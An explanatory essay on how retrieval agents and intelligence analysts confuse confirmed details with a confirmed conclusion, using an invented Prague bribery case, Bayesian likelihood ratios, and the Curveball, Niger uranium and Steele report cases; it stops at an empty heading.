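# Corroboration of facts and corroboration of claims: teaching retrieval agents the difference

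## What it takes to corroborate a conclusion

Corroboration is support for a statement from evidence independent of the original source. Journalists look for a second source before they print an allegation, detectives check an informant's story against phone records and hotel registers, and intelligence analysts ask whether two agents who report the same thing got it from the same place. Independent evidence helps because two people who learned of an event separately are unlikely to make the same mistake or tell the same lie about it.

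Corroboration is easy to misapply because a long account contains many statements, and the ones that are easy to check are seldom the ones that matter. Someone who confirms ten details of a story may still have learned very little about whether its conclusion is true. Intelligence services with large staffs have treated confirmed details as if they confirmed the conclusion, and language models that search the web for people now make the same mistake.

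A retrieval agent, or search agent, is a language model that searches for documents, reads them and answers from them. The experiments in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) used a typical one. Each search listed five results, each with a title and a 500-character preview. The agent could open any listed page, cut off at 6,000 characters, and could search and open pages for up to 20 rounds. It was then asked for a final answer and could no longer use tools. This format doesn't guarantee that the agent sees where the author of a page got the information, so it may be unable to tell whether five results come from five investigations or from one investigation and four people who read about it.

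### An invented report

Suppose a user asks a retrieval agent whether a certain official takes bribes, and the agent finds a report whose author relies on one unnamed informant. The informant says that the official flew to Prague for a conference in March and spent two nights at a hotel by the river. On the second evening he dined with a property developer. A courier who works for the developer had a room at the same hotel that night. A week later the official deposited a large sum of cash in his bank account. The informant adds that the courier had given the official the money.

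The conclusion of a report or answer is the overall claim a reader would take from it, here that the official took a payment from a courier in Prague. A component fact is a single checkable detail that supports the conclusion. The Prague report has five: the flight, the hotel stay, the dinner, the courier's room and the deposit. The linking step is the inference from the component facts to the conclusion. Here, the inference is roughly that the official and the courier were both there, the official had cash afterwards, and the informant was right about all of it, so the informant is right about the payment.

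The agent keeps searching. A passenger list and the conference programme confirm the flight. A court filing in an unrelated dispute reproduces the hotel's guest register, which lists both men. A trade magazine printed a photograph of the dinner, and the official's own asset declaration shows the deposit. The agent also finds four news articles that mention the payment, but all four rely on the original report for it. The agent can now write an answer with a dozen accurate citations, but the claim about the payment still depends on one unnamed person.

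### Evidence roots and independence

An evidence root is the original observation, interview, measurement or document that a source's support for a statement comes from. The root for the hotel stay is the guest register. The root for the payment is whatever the informant told the report's author, and the four news articles add no new root. Sources are independent when their support for the same statement comes from different evidence roots.

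He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, give this a formal version for AI agents that keep a long-term memory. They draw an arrow from each record to every record that derives from it, then follow the arrows backwards until they reach records that derive from nothing else. Those are the roots. Write R(u) for the set of accepted roots behind record u. Two records u and v are independent exactly when

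R(u) ≠ ∅, R(v) ≠ ∅ and R(u) ∩ R(v) = ∅.

In words, each record has at least one accepted root, and the two records share none. Neither set of roots can be empty, so an article of unknown origin doesn't count as an independent source just because nobody can show where its author copied it from. Rewording an article or publishing it at a different web address doesn't make it independent either, since neither changes its root.

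More citations can therefore mean less support. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with search runs that all reach the same correct answer, "1945". In one run the agent cites two documents with separate roots, and in another it cites three that share a single root. A grader that looks only at the final answer gives both runs full marks. Zhao and colleagues also examined 256 real runs of Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. In 33.2% of them, the assistant had cited several web addresses that led back to the same root. All 256 answers had already passed the service's own check for correctness, which is partly why the fault is hard to notice, since it does no visible harm until the shared root is wrong.

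Circular reporting is a special case in which one source's information returns through other channels and somebody mistakes it for confirmation. Say the informant also talks to a diplomat, who mentions the story to a foreign intelligence service. That service then sends the official's own government a note about "reporting of a payment in Prague". An investigator there who already has the informant's statement now has what looks like a separate finding from a foreign service. Each person in the chain may have acted honestly, but each left out where the information came from.

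Comparing the wording of two documents is not enough to establish whether they are independent. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026), a study of copied news, distinguishes textual similarity from information dependence, meaning that one report derives from another, and from source independence, meaning that the reporters gathered their information separately. A journalist who rewrites a wire story may keep none of its sentences, but the new report still derives from it. The paper also describes collusion, in which several outlets agree on the same false claim without copying one another. Their articles are not independent, even though the wording differs.

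### Independence depends on the statement

An evidence root is defined "for a given statement", so two sources can be independent for one statement and not for another. Suppose two newspapers cover the Prague affair. One paper's reporter telephoned the hotel, and the other's found the taxi driver who took the official there, but both copied the claim about the payment from the original report. The two articles have separate roots for the statement that the official stayed at the hotel, but they share a root for the statement that he took a payment.

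In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) assign each retrieved record to the root from which its evidence for a given claim comes. Two articles can therefore share a measurement for one claim and carry separately produced evidence for another. If a document draws on several roots, they split it into pieces with one root each or treat the combination as its own root. They count the records a search returned separately from the roots behind those records for the claim in question. In their opening example, four records come from two roots. The formal results on grouping records that follow from these definitions come later, with the question of how much a partly dependent source should count.

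An agent can therefore check carefully whether its sources are independent and still go wrong. It establishes that the two newspapers made separate enquiries about the hotel, then wrongly counts them as separate sources for the payment.

Different roots are not necessarily statistically independent, as Liu and colleagues also note. Two guests who watched the same handover across a dim lobby are two roots, but if the light was bad enough for one to mistake a folder for a packet of money, the other may well have made the same mistake.

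### Two different errors

One error is to count several reports that copy the same original source as independent support. Tracing each report back and counting the original sources fixes this, but it doesn't fix the second error, which is to treat support for the details as support for the conclusion. In the Prague case, the details of the trip have strong support from separate sources, but the step from those details to a payment lacks support. A person could trace every citation for the trip, find no copying, and be no closer to knowing whether money changed hands.

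Since details and conclusion can each have independent support or lack it, four combinations are possible.

| | Conclusion independently supported | Conclusion not independently supported |
|---|---|---|
| **Details independently supported** | Register, photograph and asset declaration confirm the details. A cleaner who has never met the informant saw the payment. | The same documents confirm the details. Only the informant speaks of a payment. |
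| **Details not independently supported** | The cleaner saw the payment. Nobody has confirmed the flight, the dinner or the deposit. | Ten articles repeat the whole story, and all ten writers had it from the informant. |

The top-right cell is the easiest to misjudge because it closely resembles the cell to its left. Both have a long list of verified facts. They differ by one witness, who may take up only a sentence in a thirty-page report.

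Confirming the details is not enough to establish a conclusion, and the cell at the bottom left shows that it is not always necessary either. If the cleaner is reliable, the official took the money, even if the informant was wrong about the dinner and never knew about the flight.

A test for independent support therefore has to be applied to the right statement. In the scheme of Zhao and colleagues, a judge checks whether at least two cited sources support an answer's core claim, and then whether those sources trace back to at least two independent roots. When the judge applies this test to the payment, the Prague answer fails, as it should. If the judge instead tested every statement and averaged the results, five of the six could pass and the answer would look well sourced.

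### Measuring support with likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule shows how much each piece of evidence ought to move a reader. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a statement are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 5% is odds of 0.05 to 0.95, or 1 to 19. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds. The rule itself is

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false).

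The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the statement is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains that evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable under the hypothesis than under its negation. Even a firmly established fact does not support a hypothesis if it is equally probable whether the hypothesis is true or false.

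We start with a 5% probability that the official took the payment, then add the confirmed hotel stay. If the payment happened, we assume a 0.95 probability that the stay the informant described would check out, since registers have gaps. If the payment is an invention, we assume 0.90, because a fabricator wants a story that a call to the hotel would confirm, and the official's trip was no secret. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the odds from 0.0526 to 0.0556 and the probability from 5% to 5.3%.

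More details of the same kind hardly help. Even if they were independent, it would take 46 of them to multiply the odds by twelve. They would actually help less than that, because a fabricator who knew about the hotel probably also knew about the flight and the dinner. A detail that only a participant could have known would have a much larger likelihood ratio. In cases involving tips to the police, courts have had to consider whether such details make a source more credible.

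We can now start again from 5% and add the cleaner's testimony instead. Suppose there is a 0.60 chance that an independent witness would come forward and describe the payment if it happened, and a 0.05 chance of such a statement, from malice or a mistake, if it did not. The ratio is 12, so the odds go from 1/19 to 12/19 and the probability from 5% to 39%. The testimony raises the probability more than the folder of travel records could, but the payment is still less likely than not. The starting point also matters, since the same testimony would take a reader who began at 20% to 75%.

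Then a newspaper reprints the cleaner's statement. An agent that takes the reprint for a second witness multiplies by 12 again, gets odds of 144/19, and arrives at 88%. That would be right for a second person who had also seen the payment and whose errors were independent of the cleaner's. But once the cleaner has spoken, the newspaper is equally likely to print her statement whether it is true or false, so the reprint has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability should stay at 39%. The agent has gone from 39% to 88% without any new evidence, and a second reprint, counted the same way, would take it to 99%.

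All these probabilities are invented, and in a real case people would argue about them. But they would be arguing about how likely the evidence would be if the conclusion were false, which is the right thing to argue about.

### When every detail is true

Confirmed details may feel like so much more than a fraction of a percentage point partly because they do raise the probability of the story as a whole. Suppose that before any checking the hotel stay has a probability of 50% and the payment 5%, and that the two are independent. The probability that both happened is then 2.5%. Once the register confirms the stay, it rises to 5%. The story is now twice as likely, but only because the stay was confirmed, and the payment is exactly as likely as before. Philosophers of science call this the problem of tacking by conjunction, because evidence that confirms a fact also raises the probability of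 that fact together with any unrelated claim tacked onto it.

Another weakness of long stories is that adding details can make them less likely to be entirely true, even as it makes them more convincing. Suppose each of the five component facts has a 90% probability, which most people would call well supported. If the facts are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.9^5, or about 59%. With ten such facts, it is about 35%. If the facts are not independent, the probability for five can be anywhere from 50% to 90%, and it reaches 90% only if they are either all true or all false. So a report in which every sentence is checked and found 90% likely to be true may still have close to an even chance of containing an error.

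Even if all five details were true, they would not imply the payment. The official was in Prague, dined with the developer, slept in the same building as the courier, and deposited cash a week later. But he may have got the cash by selling a car, and the courier may have come to deliver documents to someone else. Suppose the deposit makes a reader suspicious enough to give the payment a 30% chance once all five details are certain. The probability that the details and the payment are all true is then 0.59 × 0.30, or about 18%. (The payment alone may be likelier than that, since it could have happened even if the informant got the dinner wrong.) Better travel records can raise the 0.59 towards 1, but they don't change the 0.30.

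## Iraq's weapons: the Curveball reports and the Niger documents

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons programmes. They stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons and reported that it was trying to buy uranium abroad. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Search teams then found no biological weapons stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme.

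Three inquiries reconstructed how the agencies had used their sources. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) and the Silberman-Robb Commission's *Case Study*, part of a 2005 report to President Bush, covered the American agencies, and the Butler Review of 2004 covered the British ones. The American reports record who told what to whom, often with the exact date, so a reader can trace much of the evidence to its original sources. In the biological weapons case, analysts treated confirmed details as support for a conclusion that rested almost entirely on one man's account. In the uranium case, reports from different governments seemed to confirm one another but came from the same forged documents.

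### One engineer's reports

From early 2000 an Iraqi chemical engineer, known to American officials by the codename Curveball, told German intelligence that Iraq had built mobile biological weapons plants to evade United Nations inspectors. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), the team that searched for weapons after the invasion, he described seven production units and said that three had begun to make agent. He also gave six locations for the units and named engineers who had designed and run them.

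The Germans refused to let American officers debrief Curveball. They passed his statements to the Defense HUMINT Service, a Pentagon office that collects information from human sources, and by September 2001 that office had sent almost 100 reports from him to other American intelligence agencies. It did not try to establish whether he was reliable. Its officials told the Silberman-Robb Commission that they were only a "conduit" and that validating the source was the analysts' job. The analysts could judge whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, but they could not question him.

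The official wording grew firmer while the main source stayed the same. In December 2000 an intelligence paper attributed the claim to "credible reporting from a single source" and said the agencies could not confirm production. By October 2001 the CIA's weapons analysts had judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents. In September 2002 the CIA's director, George Tenet, told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile production. The October estimate then attributed the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources", although Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and each of the others only one. The Silberman-Robb Commission found a similar effect in the President's daily briefings, where a steady run of articles on one subject looked like accumulating evidence even when they all had the same source.

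Sources disagree even about what Curveball claimed. According to the Silberman-Robb Commission, he said he was present at a 1998 production run when an accident killed 12 workers. But five senior German intelligence officials told Drogin and Goetz, who investigated the case for the Los Angeles Times in 2005, that he never claimed to have made germ weapons or to have seen anyone else make them. If the officials were right, his account of production was second-hand, and the evidence root was someone else, whom nobody had identified.

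### What the other sources confirmed

The agencies looked for corroboration, and by late 2002 they believed they had plenty. The table shows what the Silberman-Robb Commission reports about each item.

| Supposed corroboration | What it could confirm | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| A second asylum seeker, who gave one report in June 2001 of transportable plants | The programme, if he was truthful | He retracted the claim in October 2003. The Pentagon never recalled his report. |
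| An Iraqi major whom an exile group, the Iraqi National Congress, brought forward. He gave one report in early 2002. | That Iraq decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories | The Pentagon declared him a fabricator in May 2002, but his claim still reached the estimate and the UN speech. |
| A "fourth source", who gave one report of fermentation units on trucks and railway cars | The programme, if he had direct knowledge | The CIA discovered that he was not the direct source of the information. |
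| Satellite images and other technical intelligence | That certain buildings stood where Curveball put them | Images of one important site contradicted him. |
| Iraqi military documents that UN inspectors had found | That the military had discussed "mobile fermentation" | They never showed that Iraq had built a working unit. |
| A copy of the design by American contractors | That such a unit could work | It had no bearing on whether Iraq owned one. |
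| Favourable opinions from allied services | That other professionals found him believable | One of them was itself receiving Curveball's reports and had doubts about him. |

Only the three people in the upper rows spoke directly about an Iraqi mobile programme. Five months before the estimate, the Pentagon issued a fabrication notice discrediting one of them, but did not recall his report or attach the notice to it. An analyst who opened the report therefore saw no warning, and the source's information was back in use by July 2002. For the estimate, the drafters cited a *Vanity Fair* article that quoted him as an unnamed defector. A reader who saw both the article and the intelligence report could easily have counted two defectors.

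Secretary of State Colin Powell cited all four people in his speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. He said that an engineer had been present during production, that a second source had "confirmed" transportable facilities, that a third was in a position to know, and that a defected major had confirmed the mobile laboratories. A Pentagon official who knew about the fabrication notice had attended both final meetings to check the speech, but he didn't realise that the information under discussion came from the major.

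An American officer who had met Curveball in 2000 wrote shortly before the speech that nobody had evaluated the second asylum seeker's reliability. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the officer recalled that colleagues had given the man's claim little credence when it first arrived, and asked "Why now?" Satellite images also did not show the plant where the man said it was, which analysts took as a sign that Iraq was hiding it.

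Analysts explained away a similar problem with Curveball. He had described trailers moving in and out of a site called Djerf al-Naddaf, but in 2001 two foreign services pointed out that images showed a wall across the route. The analysts suggested that the wall was temporary and might be a trick to mislead satellites. They had some grounds for this, since information from 1998 indicated that Iraqis had broken and rebuilt part of the wall. UN inspectors visited on 9 February 2003, four days after Powell's speech, and found a permanent structure.

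If an image that matches a story counts as evidence for it, a mismatch has to count against it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the layout matches if Curveball worked with the trailers there, and a 60% chance if he had merely seen the place. A match multiplies the odds that he worked with them by 0.90/0.60, or 1.5. A mismatch multiplies those odds by 0.10/0.40, or 0.25, so it should lower them more than a match raises them. If analysts accept the matches and attribute the mismatches to deception, the images can only raise their confidence in his story.

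The copied design has a different problem, which is that a competent chemical engineer could describe a workable plant whether or not Iraq had built one. The details of the test are also obscure. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* reports that Milton Leitenberg, a bioweapons expert, noticed a brief reference to the contractors' "replication" and asked what it had involved.

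After the invasion, the reasoning became circular because Curveball helped authenticate the physical evidence that seemed to prove him right. Soldiers found two trailers, and officials showed him photographs of them. He picked out components that he said resembled those he had described, and in May 2003 the CIA presented the trailers as probable weapons plants. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

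### The objection of December 2002

Before the war, one CIA officer distinguished between Curveball's details and his conclusion. She led the operations directorate's group that dealt with the German service. On 19 December 2002 she met one of the CIA's weapons analysts and an assistant to the agency's deputy director to settle how far to trust Curveball. In an email before the meeting, she acknowledged that the agencies had corroborated parts of his reporting, partly from public material and partly from intelligence that "appears to confirm that things are where he said they were". At the meeting she argued that this showed only that he had been to the location, not that he knew of any biological work there.

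The analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed and technically accurate, and that another source supported them. The assistant deferred to her as the expert on the case and then drafted a memorandum giving five reasons to believe Curveball: the technical detail, the confirmed facilities, the documents on mobile fermentation, the contractors' copy, and a second émigré's report that a mobile unit had filled munitions. The technical detail, the confirmed facilities and the contractors' copy would all be quite likely even if an engineer had invented the laboratories. The documents gave some independent support to the idea that Iraq was interested in mobile production. Only the second émigré claimed to know of a unit in use.

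The doubts continued into January, when the CIA's station in Germany warned that no service had been able to verify Curveball's information. According to another message, the weapons analysts themselves thought that what they had corroborated was either in published literature or consisted of images of places that may not have been restricted. The Silberman-Robb Commission concluded that some version of these concerns reached the deputy director, John McLaughlin, who said he didn't remember a specific warning. The commission found no evidence that anyone told Powell.

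Facts about Curveball himself finally discredited him. His former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began. Travel records the CIA obtained by January 2004 showed he was abroad at the time of the supposed accident in 1998. American officers first questioned him properly in March 2004, and he couldn't explain the wall. The CIA withdrew his reports that May.

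### How one forgery reached several governments

The uranium claim reached Washington in three reports, all from Italy's military intelligence service, which the American inquiries don't name. The first arrived in October 2001 and said that Niger planned to send Iraq several tons of uranium. The second, in February 2002, gave what it called the "verbatim text" of an agreement to sell 500 tons of yellowcake, a concentrate made from uranium ore. A third followed in March. The CIA didn't know how the Italians had obtained any of this, though a CIA analyst who asked was told that the source was "very credible".

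The agreement was a forgery. The Silberman-Robb Commission notes that the February report contains the same mistakes that exposed the documents as forged, so its text must have come from those documents. After the forgery was discovered, the CIA recalled two of the three reports and reissued the third with a warning, because the third contained some information not found in the documents.

The same documents reached Washington by other routes as well:

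- forged documents → Italian service → three CIA reports → the October 2002 estimate
- forged documents → an Italian journalist → the American embassy in Rome → the State Department and the CIA
- forged documents → the French government's initial assessment → a French official's statement to the State Department

The journalist, from the magazine *Panorama*, gave copies to the embassy on 9 October 2002 and asked for help in authenticating them. The CIA's analysts didn't try to get them because, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee, they believed they already had the exact text from the foreign service and the papers would add nothing. They were right that the papers gave no independent support. But if the two texts were the same, any flaw in the papers was also a flaw in the intelligence reports, which was a good reason to examine the papers.

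In November 2002 a French foreign ministry official told American diplomats that France had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger and believed it. This seemed to be a separate finding from a country in a position to know, since a French-led consortium ran Niger's mines. The American government did not learn until 4 March 2003 that France had based its initial assessment on the same documents.

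Anyone who counted the three routes separately made the same mistake as the agent in the Prague example that counted a reprint as a second witness. Only the first report should have made an attempted purchase seem more likely, and that increase should have disappeared once the documents proved to be fake.

Some other reports did not share this root. The estimate also mentioned Iraqi approaches in Somalia and possibly the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Most analysts considered such additional reporting unreliable at the time, according to the Silberman-Robb Commission, and the CIA later withdrew it. A US Navy report in November 2002 placed uranium for Iraq in a warehouse in Benin. An American officer visited the warehouse on 17 December and saw what appeared to be bales of cotton, but his findings weren't published until 10 February 2003. Another officer pointed out in a cable that the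 bales could have concealed something and that nobody had used a radiation detector.

### The 1999 visit

Part of the Niger story was true. The Italian report said that Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican, Wissam al-Zahawi, had planned an official trip to Niger in early 1999, and the agencies had separate reporting from 1999 about arrangements for his trip to Niger and other African countries. Several analysts cited this match in explaining why they had taken the sale seriously. The match supported the claim about the trip, but it was very little evidence of a sale, because a forger who knew about a real trip would have had good reason to build the story around it.

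In February 2002, the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador with contacts in Niger, to find out more. Niger's former prime minister, Ibrahim Mayaki, told Wilson he knew of no uranium contract with any rogue state. Mayaki also recalled that in June 1999 a businessman had pressed him to meet an Iraqi delegation to discuss "expanding commercial relations". Mayaki took this to mean the Iraqis wanted yellowcake, and let the matter drop because of UN sanctions. A former mines minister told Wilson that the French consortium's controls would make a secret shipment difficult, if not impossible.

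The CIA officer who handled Wilson's report thought its most important fact was the 1999 contact, together with Mayaki's belief that the Iraqis were interested in uranium. He took this as some confirmation of the foreign service's reporting. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Niger Conclusions* record that most analysts agreed the trip report made the original claim more credible. They gave little weight to the denials, since they expected Niger's officials to deny a sale whether or not there had been one.

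The State Department's analysts drew the opposite conclusion from the same report. They had doubted the deal from the start, because France controlled the mines and because they thought neither Niger nor Iraq would risk being caught. The ministers' account of the controls was consistent with the analysts' doubts. One of these analysts told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the report "could be read in different ways".

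The two groups were partly answering different questions. The State Department's analysts were mainly asking whether Niger would or could sell uranium, and the report gave them reasons to say no. The others were asking whether Iraq had shown interest, and Mayaki's recollection gave them some evidence that it had, though it was weak. In his account the Iraqis had not mentioned uranium, so he was guessing when he interpreted a trade meeting as an attempt to buy it. Wilson later told the committee that Mayaki had steered the conversation away from trade.

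The distinction disappeared when the United States briefed the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, in February 2003. A declassified government paper on the Justice Department website records the claim that "two streams of reporting" suggested an Iraqi attempt to acquire uranium. One stream was reports from the foreign intelligence service, and the other was Wilson's trip. The streams had separate sources, but one was a forged contract and the other was a man who said he knew of no contract and had inferred what some visitors wanted. The closest the two streams came to agreeing was that Iraqis had approached Niger in 1999.

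### The Butler Review's contrary finding

On 24 September 2002 the British government published a dossier stating that Iraq had "sought" significant quantities of uranium from Africa. President Bush attributed the claim to the British in his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003. But the previous October the CIA had persuaded the White House to cut a similar line from another speech because it considered the evidence weak, and its deputy director had told senators that the British had overstated the claim.

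The Butler Review nevertheless found both the British claim and Bush's sentence "well-founded". The Washington Times (2004) quoted its main reasons. Everyone accepted that Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999. Britain had intelligence from several different sources that they went to acquire uranium, which the review found credible because uranium made up almost three-quarters of Niger's exports. The review also cited separate intelligence about Iraqi enquiries in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and noted that Britain had claimed only that Iraq sought uranium, not that it had bought any. Finally, it said that the exposure of the forged documents did not undermine Britain's assessment, because Britain did not have them when it made that assessment.

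Iraq's past purchases made an approach to Niger more plausible. According to the review's uranium pages, reprinted in *Niger Uranium, Some Background III* (2005), Iraq had bought large quantities of ore from Niger, Portugal and Brazil in the late 1970s. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Saddam's Man in Niger* based its argument on the timing of al-Zahawi's trip in February 1999, soon after the UN inspectors had left Iraq and American aircraft had bombed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Merit Seen in Claims That Iraq Sought Uranium* concluded that the two governments may have had better grounds for their claims than most people had thought.

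Others disputed the claim. A month before the review reported, two members of Parliament, Jones and Smith (2004), told it of their "grave doubts" in *The 'uranium from Africa' claim*. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a think tank in Washington, responded to the review's finding by arguing that a sale was always highly improbable, even if Iraq had attempted one. This is a good answer to fears of an Iraqi bomb made with Niger's uranium, but it doesn't show whether Iraq tried to buy any. The CIA addressed that narrower claim more directly when it changed its mind in June 2003. After setting aside the forgeries, it told its director that the remaining reports were not enough to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium from abroad.

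One reason to take the finding seriously is that the review's members could read secret intelligence that its critics could not. But the published reasons refer to "several different sources" without showing where each one got its information. French intelligence had also looked like a different source until somebody asked about its documents. Niger's dependence on uranium does not establish why Iraqis went there, since diplomats also travel to seek political support, and al-Zahawi visited other countries on the same trip. The finding reasonably defends what the British government said, given the intelligence it had. It is weaker evidence that Iraq sought uranium, especially as the Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had not tried to restore its ability to build nuclear weapons after 1991.

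### What the agencies could have found out at the time

It would be unfair to fault the October 2002 estimate for omitting facts that emerged later, such as Curveball's travel records or the second asylum seeker's retraction. Analysts also had good reason to suspect Iraq, which had concealed a large biological weapons programme until 1995. Tracing the reports to their original sources could not have shown them that Iraq had no such weapons.

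The distinction could have shown the drafters how little evidence they had for their confidence. By October 2002 the files contained reports from one defector whom no American had debriefed, a known fabricator, and two other people who had each made a single report. If the drafters had removed the fabricator and separated the confirmed sites from the alleged activity, they could have written something like: "One defector has described mobile weapons plants in detail. Two other sources have each made one similar report. We have confirmed some of the places he described, but not what he says happened there." This is close to what the agencies had written in December 2000. This wording could also have changed decisions inside the CIA. In autumn 2002 a division chief heard that the Germans thought Curveball might be a fabricator, but he considered it "no big deal" because he assumed that the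 case had other strong sources.

Even earlier, in February 2002, CIA analysts told Vice President Dick Cheney that the information behind the uranium claim came "exclusively" from one foreign service. The reporting they already had gave 7 July 2000 as a Wednesday, when it was a Friday. The American embassy in Niger noticed that the report overstated the country's annual uranium production by 1,000 tons. Both mistakes were reasons to ask for the original document, though neither proves forgery, since genuine papers also contain wrong dates and figures.

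The original arrived that October. A State Department analyst quickly noticed that it had an odd stamp, and that a companion paper with the same stamp described an absurd military alliance that included both Iraq and Iran. His office offered copies to the other agencies on 16 October. Investigators later found a set in a CIA vault, where somebody had filed it without passing it on. On 13 January 2003 the State Department analyst emailed colleagues that the purchase agreement was probably a hoax, and the CIA's weapons analysts obtained copies three days later. They noticed some inconsistencies but did not warn the White House before the State of the Union address on 28 January. The nuclear inspectorate received the papers in February and reported within a few weeks that they were fakes.

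Powell prepared his UN speech in the same weeks. CIA officials told him there were doubts about the Niger reporting, and he left it out but kept the Curveball reports.

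## The Steele reports: confirmed details, unconfirmed allegations

In October 2016 the FBI asked a secret court for permission to monitor Carter Page, who had advised Donald Trump's presidential campaign on foreign policy. The FBI had to show probable cause to believe that Page was a Russian agent. Its allegation that he had taken part in Russia's interference in the election relied entirely on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer who ran a consulting firm. As with Curveball, investigators could confirm some details but not the conclusion. Steele was also further from the events than Curveball claimed to be, since he had witnessed nothing himself and depended on one main informant, whom the FBI called the Primary Sub-source. That informant collected information from other people.

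The court approved the application under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) on 21 October and later granted three renewals, so the surveillance lasted about eleven months. The main account of the affair is *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019), by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General. The office examined what the FBI knew at the time and did not try to establish for itself whether Steele was right.

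Steele's client was Fusion GPS, a Washington research company working for a law firm that represented the Democratic National Committee. His motives were therefore open to question, but a biased source can still be right, and the FBI had reason to look into what he reported.

### Four reports on Page and the campaign

Before Steele's reports arrived, the FBI knew that Page had dealt with Russian intelligence officers. In August 2016, government lawyers decided that this was not enough for a FISA application. The investigators received six of Steele's reports on 19 September and went back to the lawyers the same day. One FBI lawyer described the resulting application as "essentially a single source FISA". It drew on four of his reports, numbered 80, 94, 95 and 102.

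In Report 94, Steele wrote that Page had held two secret meetings in Moscow in July 2016: one with Igor Sechin, the head of the oil company Rosneft, about lifting sanctions on Russia, and one with Igor Divyekin, a Kremlin official, about compromising material on Hillary Clinton. The FBI confirmed that Page had been in Moscow that month. It also learned that he had met a different Rosneft official, Andrey Baranov, who Page said might have mentioned the possible sale of a stake in the company. In a later report, Steele wrote that Sechin had offered Page the brokerage on such a stake. The FBI's supervisory analyst thought "Sechin" could be a garbled version of "Baranov". If so, the story was based on a real contact with a different man, and mentioning a sale would not amount to offering a bribe. The FBI could not prove or disprove a meeting with Sechin.

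Report 95 contained the broadest allegation, a "well-developed conspiracy of co-operation" between the campaign and the Kremlin, with Page as an intermediary for the campaign manager, Paul Manafort. Under the alleged deal, Russia would leak the Democrats' emails through WikiLeaks, and in return the campaign would play down Russia's intervention in Ukraine. The FBI cited news articles reporting that the campaign had softened the Republican Party's platform on arming Ukraine. Such a change would be likely whether there was a bargain or the candidate simply wanted better relations with Russia. The FBI later obtained information that Page had played no part in the platform change. Page had told an FBI informant in August 2016 that he had "literally never met" Manafort. The case agent saw no contradiction, reasoning that Manafort could have used Page without speaking to him.

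In Report 102, on 10 August, Steele credited Page with the idea that leaking the emails would move supporters of Bernie Sanders, Clinton's defeated rival, to Trump. As The Washington Times (2019) points out, the security company CrowdStrike had blamed Russian military units for the hack in June, and the Clinton campaign had said in July that Moscow leaked the emails to hurt her. Only Page's role was new, and the FBI found no corroboration for it.

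Report 80 was about the campaign more generally. In it, Steele wrote that the Kremlin had collected compromising information on Clinton for years and had been passing it to Trump's team.

| Component fact | Already public? | Allegation it seemed to support |
|---|---|---|
| Page was in Moscow in July 2016. | Yes | He secretly met Sechin and Divyekin there. |
| Other people in the reports existed, and some held the Russian government posts Steele gave them. | Mostly | They had secret dealings with Page or the campaign. |
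| The press reported that the campaign had softened the platform on Ukraine. | Yes, in July and August 2016 | Page and others traded policy on Ukraine for leaked emails. |
| Russia had hacked the Democrats, and somebody had leaked their emails. | Yes, by July 2016 | Page helped devise the leak. |

Someone who collected rumours about Page would probably have got all of these facts right too, which is a reason to give them little weight. American courts, though, have disagreed about how much confirmed innocent details can support an informant's accusation.

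### What the FBI could check

FBI analysts entered each statement from the reports in a spreadsheet and noted who had supplied it and whether anything confirmed it. The spreadsheet left out some highly classified material. By September 2017, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the FBI had corroborated only limited information, much of it public. It could confirm mainly dates, places and people's jobs from the sub-sources' reporting. It had corroborated none of the specific allegations against Page.

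This pattern arises partly because some claims are easier to check than others. A flight or a job title leaves records that many people can see, whereas perhaps only the two participants know about a secret meeting. Peter Strzok, who helped lead the investigation, said that with such claims the FBI "couldn't necessarily prove it and couldn't disprove it either". The claims that analysts can test are therefore a poor sample of the whole. If they confirm nine out of ten public facts, they learn that the source is good at collecting public facts, but not how often the source is right about secret meetings. Some of Steele's more serious claims were checkable, and the FBI determined that two were false: that Trump's lawyer Michael Cohen had met Kremlin representatives in Prague, and that Trump's team had helped pay hackers.

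In early 2017 the FBI unit that assesses informants reviewed Steele. It found no corroboration for his election reporting in the records it searched, but left this out of its written report. The unit's head explained that it normally recorded what it had positively found. Bill Priestap, who ran the FBI's counterintelligence division, said the omission defeated the purpose of the review. Readers of the report could not tell whether the unit had found no corroboration or had never looked for any.

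Two FBI intelligence officials objected to calling the election reporting "uncorroborated". They argued that facts differ from allegations and that the FBI had confirmed some of the facts. They were right, but the same distinction means that the confirmed facts should not have made the allegations look stronger. Labeling a whole report "corroborated" or "uncorroborated" will be misleading, so each statement should have its own label.

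### What the Woods procedures verified

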